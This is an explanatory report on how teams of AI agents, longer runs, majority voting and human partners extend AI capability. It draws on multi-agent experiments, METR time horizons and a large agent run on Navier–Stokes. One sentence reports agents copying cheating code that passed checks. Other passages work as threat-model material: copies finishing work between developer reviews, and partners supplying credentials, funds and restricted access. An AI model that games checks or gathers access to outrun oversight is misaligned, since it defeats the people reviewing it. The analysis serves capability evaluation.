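If five communicating agents beat five separate ones, an operator with 100 agents might put them all in one team. Wang and colleagues compared one team of 100 with 100 separate agents, and with the best result from ten separate teams of ten. Most of their agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model with 27 billion parameters. The 12 tasks ranged from locating a source of groundwater pollution to exploiting a browser vulnerability. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on the browser task, and teammates shared a forum but had no manager.

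With 100 agents, the ten teams beat the separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average. The largest gain came on a formal mathematics task, in which agents fill gaps in a computer-checked version of Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series. The best of the 100 separate agents closed 19.0% of the gaps, less than the teams' average of 23.2%, and the best team closed 54.8%.

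Wang and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple statistical model. Suppose that the scores of separate attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of N attempts is then approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N).

This approximation is somewhat high. For N = 100, it puts the expected best score 3.0σ above the average, while the exact figure is 2.5σ. But it does show how slowly the expected best score rises with more copies. Calculated exactly, increasing the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 1.3σ.

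Teamwork raises the mean score, μ. On a machine-learning task scored out of 100, single agents averaged 52.1 with a σ of 11.8. A bell curve with those values predicts 81.7 for the best of 100 agents, close to the measured 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a σ of 8.5, which predicts 92.1 for the best of ten teams, and the measured value was 95.1. Ten teams make only a tenth as many attempts as 100 single agents, but their best score is higher because their average is so much higher. One team of 100 makes only one attempt, so it can't benefit from taking the best of several.

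The bell curve also shows how teamwork could change the p in the repeated-attempts formula. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score 6σ above the mean. Suppose working in a team of ten raises the mean by 2σ (Wang and colleagues measured a range of 0.5σ to 4.4σ) without changing the spread. The target is then 4σ above the new mean, and p is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. One team of ten would be over 3,000 times as likely to reach the target as ten separate agents.

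Real scores rarely follow a bell curve that far out, and in these experiments the model's predictions were often wrong well before that point, though it correctly predicted which method would win on 9 of the 12 tasks. On one task, speeding up a program for graphics chips, it predicted a best score of 15.5 for 100 separate agents. Their scores clustered just below 12, and going from 50 agents to 100 raised the best score only from 11.77 to 11.83. Most teams got past this ceiling, with the average team reaching 13.1 and the best of ten teams reaching 16.5.

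### Where larger teams stop improving

Wang and colleagues ran larger teams on four of the tasks, and scores fell on all four when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. On two tasks, the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 separate agents.

A likely reason is that teammates copy each other. In one run, an agent found a new best solution, and within ten minutes six of its eight teammates had submitted it too. Copying spreads progress in a small team, but in a large one it can end the search for alternatives because everybody starts improving the same solution. Cheating spread similarly in Vaid's experiments, when teammates saw code that had passed.

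But the evidence for this decline is weak. Each task had only one or two runs with 100 agents, and at that size the forum's index listed only the newest 100 posts and the unread ones. A better forum might have changed the best team size. The best size also depends on the task, since two teams of 50 both reached the maximum score of 100 on the machine-learning task.

Putting one agent in charge of the others lowered performance on the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues report this comparison. The workers reported only to the manager, which became a bottleneck. On the groundwater task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the average of 76.5 for teams without a manager.

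### Copies against a stronger model

Running many copies of a weak model can substitute for buying a stronger one. Wang and colleagues compared their teams with GPT-5.6-sol, a much more capable model, at equal cost. A team of ten small models costs about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. On the Carleson task, one GPT-5.6-sol agent beat one team. But eight teams cost as much as five GPT-5.6-sol agents, and the best of the eight teams closed 52.0% of the gaps, compared with 47.9% for the best of the five agents. The teams won on four of the eight tasks with enough data. GPT-5.6-sol scored well, but its results varied little between runs, so running it more times added little.

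On the one task where the researchers tested it, giving each agent more time was less effective than adding agents. Single agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working as a team for six hours, at the same total cost as one agent working for twelve, averaged 57.4. The better of two separate six-hour agents averaged 57.6, so for teams of two the benefit came from having a second attempt, and communication added nothing. The six-hour scores were taken halfway through twelve-hour runs, and agents with a six-hour deadline might have paced themselves differently.

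The advantage of teams also depends on the model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model than Qwen3.8-27B, separate agents did slightly better than teams on the Carleson task at every budget, and three of the eight tasks were ties. Teams help most when a single agent makes some progress but seldom gets far. They help less when a single agent already does well, because there is little room to improve, or when nearly every attempt fails, because teammates have little to share. Capability limits usually concern tasks at which single agents rarely succeed, so testing only single agents could easily miss what a team can do. Wang and colleagues give a similar warning based on the browser task, where teams also scored higher.

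### Training a model to work in a group

Most of the gains so far came from ordinary models given a shared log or forum and a note on how to use it. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, instead trained a model for group work. One instance acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running the same model. During training, every member received the same reward, based on what the whole organization achieved before a deadline.

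The benefit varied widely by task type. The table gives scores in percent for selected benchmarks. The fourth column of scores is for a single agent that had to produce as much text as the eight-hire organization before it could submit. The last column is for the eight separate agents followed by a selector.

| Task | One agent | Two hires | Eight hires | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate agents |
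|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO-Internal) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Web-style search (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Olympiad proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8 | 43.7 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Hard programming (SWE-Bench Pro V2) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
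| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

Results on work that divides naturally, such as the professional tasks, kept improving as the organization grew. Results on proofs and hard programming were better with two specialists than with eight. On the command-line tasks, organizations of every size scored below a single agent. Coordination explains part of the difference. In the longer training tasks, it rose from 12% of working time with one specialist to 30% with eight.

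Most of the gain came from using more computation. On the 11 benchmarks where the eight-hire organization beat a single agent, giving the single agent the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the improvement. The organization's clearer advantage was speed. It reached similar average scores in about a third of the single agent's time, for example 48 minutes per olympiad problem instead of 132. These times are calculated at a standard 50 output tokens per second, so they exclude delays from busy servers.

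This result is less favourable to teamwork than Park's and Wang's. One possible reason is that many of these benchmarks require a single final answer and give no running score, so agents can't easily tell which of their teammates' partial results to copy. But that can't be the whole explanation, because EdgeBench, the source of five of Wang's tasks, gives a running score in most of them. The eight-hire organization scored 18.1% there, against 18.5% for a single agent. Having a chief executive may also have hurt performance, since Wang's managed teams did badly, though the specialists in Zarov's organizations could also message each other directly.

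Training strongly affected whether a model could use the organization. The trained model scored higher as an eight-hire organization than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia developed from the same base model, and Inkling Small, a larger model, each scored lower as an organization on 12 of the 16. Zarov and colleagues note that these two models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Either way, an evaluator who tested a model without this training in the same scaffold would conclude that copies don't help, and a modest amount of further training could make that conclusion false.

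### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest group of agents with a published result worked for OpenAI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and found it 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to produce a computer-checked version. The work on this problem used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages between agents.

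OpenAI's staff made many of the decisions that shaped the search. They picked the problems and assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one, on the related Euler equations, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and switched them to a more fully trained version of the model when it became available. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and send them to the others in prompts. The successful group had received one of these prompts.

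Ideas may also have come from outside. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the method that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

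It is unclear how much the number of agents contributed. Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of such systems, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent." According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Brown gave most of the credit to the new model and said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tested this because such runs are expensive. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The blogger Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

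Brown is probably right that the model mattered most, in the sense that 10,000 copies of a much weaker model would have had nothing worth sharing. Park's teams show the same dependence, since 21 of the 25 puzzle games were too hard for every team of five. But dividing the credit by percentage means little if the result needed both the model and the number of copies. At 50 tokens per second, a single instance would need about 82 years to write 130 billion tokens. Even if nine tenths of that output was wasted, a single instance would need about eight years to write the rest.

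Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reports how group size affects performance. According to Understanding AI, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, and further agents added much less. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. So for that model and task, going from 10 agents to 100 mostly saved time.

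### "Sooner" and "otherwise never"

When a group of copies succeeds at a task, a single copy might also have succeeded with more time, or it might have kept failing however long it ran. To find out which, an evaluator has to give a single copy as much total effort as the group had. Comparing the group with one ordinary run would show only that more effort helps.

Park and colleagues made this comparison on two of the puzzle games, giving a single agent five times the usual number of moves. On SB26, teams of five finished the game in 15% of trials, the best of five separate agents finished in about 8%, and the single agent with extra moves never finished. The gap was larger on LP85, where teams finished in 65% of trials but none of the 64 ordinary solo attempts cleared the fourth level. The single agent with extra moves had a success rate of no more than 10% on any level.

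Zero successes in 64 attempts doesn't show that a solo agent can never succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4.6% per attempt. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 23 separate agents succeeds would match the team's 65%. The true rate is probably much lower, since the solo agents stopped several levels short of the end, but 64 attempts are too few to tell a rate of one in a thousand from zero.

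There is also a general reason to doubt that communicating copies can do anything that a single copy could never do. One machine could run all five teammates in turn, by giving each its own context, letting it take a step, saving its notes to the shared log and moving on to the next. Apart from effects of timing, this would produce the same results as the team, about five times more slowly. A single long context is different, because it doesn't get five fresh starts or five separate lines of thought. So it was one agent working in one continuous session that failed on LP85. The model's weights were sufficient, and a claim that the model could not solve LP85 would have been false even though all 64 solo tests supported it.

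Even if copies only save time, that can affect whether a capability limit holds. If a developer reviews a system every week, a group of copies that takes four days to do a task that would take one instance two years can finish it between reviews. How much time copies save depends on how much of the work has to be done in sequence. In Zarov's organizations, between 26% and 50% of the output tokens on most benchmarks were on the longest chain of steps that had to run in sequence. Even with no other delays, such a group can finish at most two to four times as fast as a single agent writing the same number of tokens, and adding specialists won't help unless they also shorten that chain.

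## What does a longer run add?

In some jobs, some steps need the result of the step before. A programmer often can't see the second bug until they fix the first, and nobody can analyse the full results of an experiment that is still running. These steps take serial time, which extra copies can't shorten. The rest of the job is parallel work, which many copies can do at once.

Amdahl's law describes a job that contains both. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967. If a share s of the work is serial and N workers divide the rest evenly, they finish faster than a single worker by a factor of

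1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If a job would take one instance 100 days, 10 of them on serial steps, ten instances would need 10 days for the serial steps and 9 for the rest. They would finish in 19 days, about 5.3 times as fast. A hundred instances would need 10.9 days, and 10,000 would need just over 10. No number of copies could finish the job in a week, because the serial steps alone take 10 days.

The formula overestimates the benefit of large groups because it leaves out coordination, which took 30% of the working time in Zarov's eight-specialist organizations. It can also underestimate the benefit because it assumes that the job stays the same. Operators with more copies often give them more to try, such as 1,000 designs where a single instance would have tried three. The serial chain is no shorter, but the group gets more done each day.

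AI systems spend some of their serial time waiting. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, distinguishes work that ends when the agent delivers its result from work that stays open while other people review it or later events reopen it. A model that thinks ten times faster can't make a reviewer answer sooner or a training run on a fixed set of chips finish sooner. A system trying to build a better optimizer would probably spend much of its serial time on training runs, so calendar time may limit it more than the amount of text it can write.

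### Speed and quality

People have long disputed whether enough time can make up for a weaker mind. In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. He evidently thought not, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog might do better. On this view, more time lets a mind do more of what it already can, but doesn't give it abilities it lacks.

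Bostrom's speed superintelligence starts from a human mind instead. In his example, a simulated human brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That doesn't contradict Vinge, because the same mind could have written the thesis at normal speed.

The most ambitious claim about what extra time can add comes from the theory of computation. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can imitate any other machine of its kind, given enough memory and time. The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar claim about understanding in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are already universal explainers, so another mind could surpass them only in speed and memory, and people could add both. On this view, a dog lacks this universality, but a general reasoner with enough memory and time could reach any result that another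 reasoner can.

The weak point of this reply is the time the work may take. A clerk with pencil and paper could work through the program of an AI system far cleverer than the clerk. But a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of the small one that Wang and colleagues used, needs roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment it writes. At one operation per second, the clerk would spend about 1,700 years on a single fragment. A clerk who didn't already have the program, and had to find it by trying every possible one, would face twice as many candidates for each extra bit of length.

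Universality therefore holds when there is no deadline, and we can infer almost nothing from it about a run of several weeks. Vinge's argument holds for a system that has no chance of taking some necessary step, since no amount of time would help it. Bostrom's example applies to a system that can take every kind of step needed but hasn't had time to take enough of them.

Whether a language model can keep notes during a long run depends largely on its scaffold. Once the model's context is full, the run has to stop or lose some information. If the scaffold lets the model save files and read them again later, the same model can keep working for days. Xu and colleagues describe OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as agents that support work over several days and sessions when suitable software organizes that work.

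### Errors in a long chain

A longer run also has more opportunities to go wrong. If a run has 1,000 steps, each with a 1% chance of an error that ruins the result, it succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.004%, or one in 23,000.

Now suppose three instances do every step independently and the run uses the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of the three make an error, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The whole run then succeeds about 74% of the time. With five instances per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. A run of a million steps at the same error rate needs only nine instances per step for a 98.8% chance of success.

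The mathematician John von Neumann developed this idea in lectures in 1952, when computers ran on unreliable vacuum tubes. He showed how a machine made of faulty parts could still compute reliably if it carried out each operation several times and took the majority result. The parts that counted the votes could also fail, so the method worked only if each part failed rarely enough. With language models, ordinary code can count the votes with almost no errors.

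*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more. Meyerson's system, MAKER, made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

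MAKER uses a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every vote on a move. The call contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the position it leads to. MAKER keeps collecting replies until one of them is ahead of every other by k votes. If each reply is right with probability p and all the wrong replies agree with each other, the right one wins with probability

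1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Short replies were wrong about one time in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three, which Meyerson and colleagues used, would give a 99.9% chance. Even if one reply in ten were wrong, a lead of eight votes would give about a 98% chance. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so total computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

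MAKER can collect the votes for one move in parallel, but it can't start a move until it has the position from the previous one. Extra copies make a long run possible, but at an assumed two seconds per move, the run would take 24 days however many copies voted.

This experiment tested only execution. Every call included the strategy, and a few lines of code could solve the puzzle instantly. Meyerson and colleagues chose such a task to separate following a plan from finding one. They add that models usually propose the same strategy when nobody supplies it. Still, the result removes only one reason to think a weak system can't do a long job, which is that it will eventually make a mistake. It doesn't show whether the system would know what to do.

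### When voting works

Voting helps only if the copies make their mistakes on different steps. Suppose each copy still has a 1% error rate, but on one step in a thousand every copy makes the same mistake. A run of 1,000 steps then has only a 37% chance of avoiding all such steps, and adding more votes can't raise it. Voting also lowers accuracy on steps the model usually gets wrong. If the model gets a step right 40% of the time, and its wrong answers agree, a majority vote among five copies is right 32% of the time, and one among 101 copies only about 2%.

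In the Hanoi runs, errors were close to independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that it got wrong both times. But one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. To limit such cases, MAKER discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Beyond about 700 tokens, roughly one reply in ten was wrong, apparently because the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. Repairing badly formatted replies instead of discarding them led to more moves where the first two votes were both wrong.

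The other condition is that someone can compare or check the answers. MAKER could count votes because two calls that chose the same move wrote the same thing. If three instances choose which learning algorithm to try next, they may give three different answers, and any majority will probably favour the most conventional idea. Best-of-n sampling can keep a rare good idea if a verifier recognizes it, but a majority vote discards it. Building an optimizer involves some steps that a test can check, such as whether a training program runs, and others that nobody can check until much later, such as the choice of research direction.

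Real work is also more forgiving than the puzzle in one respect, since many errors can be undone. An agent that sees a test fail can go back and change its code, but this requires some memory of what it did, which the single-move calls don't have. *LEAD* (2026), which tries the same one-step-at-a-time method on the Towers of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, explains that discarding the history prevents errors from building up in the context. But a call that receives only the current position can't detect that an earlier call went wrong.

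### How long a task can AI systems finish?

Most work has no agreed list of steps, so researchers often measure its length by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the agent is likely to complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, hires experts to do its software tasks, runs each agent six times on every task, and fits a curve to the success rates.

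A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent can't get a long horizon by doing many short jobs. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 workers could each do one. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The horizon therefore roughly measures how long a sequence of dependent steps a system can complete.

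METR's first paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours by February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its task collection. When it enlarged the collection, METR (2026) noted that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

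In November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Such judgment is hard to check, so voting and repeated attempts do little to improve it.

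A horizon is only one point on a curve, and a capability limit depends on the part of the curve far beyond it. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Its success rates would then fall like the amount of a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the agent completes a task of length t with probability

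2^(−t/T).

An agent with a 10-hour horizon would complete 25% of 20-hour tasks and 0.1% of 100-hour tasks. The model fits tasks with many steps, where a failure at any step can end the attempt.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, which let the rate change during a task. The formula for the chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)ᵏ), where k = 1 means a constant failure rate and a smaller k means the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was clearly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people.

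The change matters most for long tasks. With a 10-hour horizon and k = 0.6, an agent completes about 6% of 100-hour tasks, over 60 times as many as it would under the constant rate. A person with the same horizon would complete about 20%. On very short tasks, the agent is less reliable than the constant rate implies.

Figures from real research work show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would have cut 46% to about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, where a constant rate predicts about 5% for the longer tasks. Both pairs imply a k between 0.4 and 0.5, although longer tasks may also differ in kind. The October agents' 46% success rate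 on two-to-four-hour tasks is far below what METR's horizons for earlier models might suggest. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

The falling failure rate may reflect differences between tasks rather than agents becoming more careful as they go. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that suit a model would then make up a growing share of its successes as length increases, even if its failure rate on any single task never changed. To the extent that this explains the falling rate, checking every step would help little on the tasks the model always fails.

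The exact horizons are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions about the human times. However, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than typical ones.

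The curve is hardest to estimate at high reliability. Ord reports that Hamilton's formula gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. METR (2026) calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths. It also warns against reading much into horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained, whereas people usually collaborate on work that long.

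### More tokens for a single run

METR varies the length of the task, but an evaluator can instead keep the task the same and vary how much the system may read and write while working on it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compared three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The five main benchmarks cover advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), expert questions from many fields (Humanity's Last Exam), command-line tasks (TerminalBench), programming (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). Earlier results on two hacking benchmarks brought the number of models to 12.

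In the main experiment, each run had a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary written by the model. The model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it received a verdict on each answer, and in the other half only confirmation that the scaffold had saved the answer. A run ended when the budget ran out, when the model learned that it had succeeded, or when another AI model judged that at least three answers in a row were essentially the same.

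McFadyen and colleagues report that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score on FrontierMath by 11.7 ± 11.0 percentage points. They used only 12 problems, so the average gain was 1.4 problems per model.

In the table, "usual budget" is the top of the range in published tests, and gains are in percentage points. The "per tenfold" column is each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases in the budget. The last column shows how much better ten separate runs do than one long run with the same total budget, if the ten count as a success when at least one of them succeeds.

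| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold | Gain from splitting into ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
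| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 28.3 |

The gain on TerminalBench was only 1.3 points, but the tested budget was just 1.4 times the usual one. Per tenfold increase in budget, scores rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, though an estimate from such a small increase is rough. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, over the last doubling of the budget, it is rising at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on a set of 71 hacking exercises at 50 million.

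On FrontierMath, the oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. On the other hacking benchmark, a simulated attack with 32 stages and a budget of 100 million tokens, the curves were flat for both the oldest and the newest of the five models tested. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed unable to get any further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the stages.

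Newer models gain more from large token budgets mainly because they can solve harder problems and solve them more consistently. They didn't always use fewer tokens to solve a given problem. An older model that has stopped making progress gains little from another 9 million tokens, while a newer one can use them for a long search that eventually succeeds. A test with a small budget would miss that difference, so it may understate the newer model's capabilities more than the older one's.

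Separate attempts have become less useful for the same reason. If a model usually solves a problem in one long run, it gains little from starting again. Splitting 10 million tokens among ten runs also leaves each with only 1 million, which may be too few for a hard problem. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The benefit of splitting fell with newer models on all five benchmarks, though this trend is based on only six models. Wang's small-model agents, which barely improved when they worked for twelve hours instead of six, may therefore be a poor guide to how larger models use extra time.

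These scores measure whether a right answer turned up during a run, even if the model didn't know which answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without verdicts, success rates fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone without a reliable verifier would get less from a long run than the main figures suggest.

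### Why a curve may go flat

A flat curve could mean that the model has reached its limit or that the test prevented it from using the extra budget. Among the runs without verdicts, 94% of those on FrontierMath and all of those on HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. The other 6% of the FrontierMath runs used up their tokens. A higher token cap would not have changed the runs that ended in repetition, but a different prompt or a teammate with another idea might have.

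On HealthBench, a single run gained almost nothing from 10 million tokens, but dividing those tokens among ten fresh runs raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, where success meant scoring above the median. The models could produce better answers but seldom did after committing to a first one. Splitting began to help at a total of only about 23,000 tokens.

Feedback had a similar effect on Humanity's Last Exam. Further submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right, compared with 9 when they were not. This feedback helped much less on some other benchmarks, possibly because the model could already test its own work. On TerminalBench, for example, it could run commands and see the results.

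Other parts of the set-up can flatten a curve. A time limit may stop a run before it has used all its tokens, and a summary may leave out a detail that would have ruled out a dead end. On HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, models had no tools, so a model that didn't know a fact couldn't look it up however many tokens it had. McFadyen and colleagues mention missing knowledge as one possible reason for the flat HealthBench curves, along with a poorly suited scaffold and a judge that couldn't distinguish good answers from better ones. They tried only one scaffold, which was deliberately simple, and describe their results as a lower bound.

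A curve that really is flat can also start rising again beyond the tested range, for example if a problem needs long preparation before it can be answered. The largest budget in the study was 100 million tokens per run, including everything the model read. OpenAI's agents wrote 1,300 times as many tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

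## What do human partners supply?

Copies of a model all have the same gaps in knowledge, and extra time helps only if they can find the missing facts. People have different gaps, so a person who knows a missing fact can add more than thousands of further copies.

Suppose a task needs five skills and an attempt succeeds only if all five work. If the skills succeed or fail independently, the chance of success is the product of their five probabilities. A system with a 0.9 chance on each of four skills and 0.01 on the fifth succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.01, or about 0.66%. A human partner who raises the fifth to 0.9 brings this to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Perfecting one of the other four skills instead would bring it only to about 0.73%. The economist Michael Kremer used the same multiplication in his "O-ring" theory of production (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed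 the space shuttle Challenger.

The partner also makes extra copies more useful. Copies help much with the fifth step only if they don't all fail it on the same tasks. If the 0.01 means that the model has the knowledge it needs for one task in a hundred and lacks it for the rest, all the copies fail on the same 99. They can still make the other four steps almost certain to succeed, but that raises the overall chance of success from 0.7% to at most 1%. With the partner, the same copies could raise it from 59% to nearly 90%.

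The product overstates the need for a partner if there is a way around the fifth skill, such as downloading a finished component, and overstates the partner's value if the two sides communicate badly.

### Kinds of contribution

Knowledge is only one of the things a system may lack. The table gives invented examples from a project to build a learning system.

| Contribution | Example | Could the system manage without a partner? |
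|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Knowing why a certain kind of training run fails | Sometimes, by experiment, if experiments are cheap |
| Choice of problem | Picking one of ten research directions | Yes, if it can afford to try all ten |
| Judgement of partial results | Seeing that a good score comes from leaked test answers | Yes, if it has a reliable verifier |
| Physical work | Replacing a failed cooling pump | Only with robots |
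| Money | Paying for chips | Only if it controls funds |
| Access | Logging in to a restricted cluster | Only if it already has the credentials or can obtain them |
| Legal standing | Signing the lease on a data centre | No, a person or company has to sign |

More copies and more time can make up for some of the first three contributions, but they do little to replace the last four. A partner may need no skill and only a few minutes to supply one of those four. Budgeted human hours are therefore a poor measure of what people added.

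Partners also differ in how much they know about the project's aim. An engineer who knows that the project is meant to produce a strong optimizer can say whether a partial result is progress toward that goal. A technician who replaces a pump, or a cloud company that rents out chips, sees an ordinary job and can do it just as well without knowing the aim.

A human partner may need to know little to be useful. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes Left to Solve, a website that an engineering student in France launched in November 2026. Participants connect their own AI agents to the site, and the agents pick open mathematical problems and submit proofs. Within days the site reported 2,616 solutions, many of them to minor problems about number sequences. The participants supplied access to models they had already paid for and didn't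 have to understand the mathematics.

### What trials of people with AI have measured

Most trials compare people who use AI with people who don't, which measures what AI adds to people. A capability limit on a group that includes people also depends on what they add to the AI. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes both comparisons, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone, the people or the AI.

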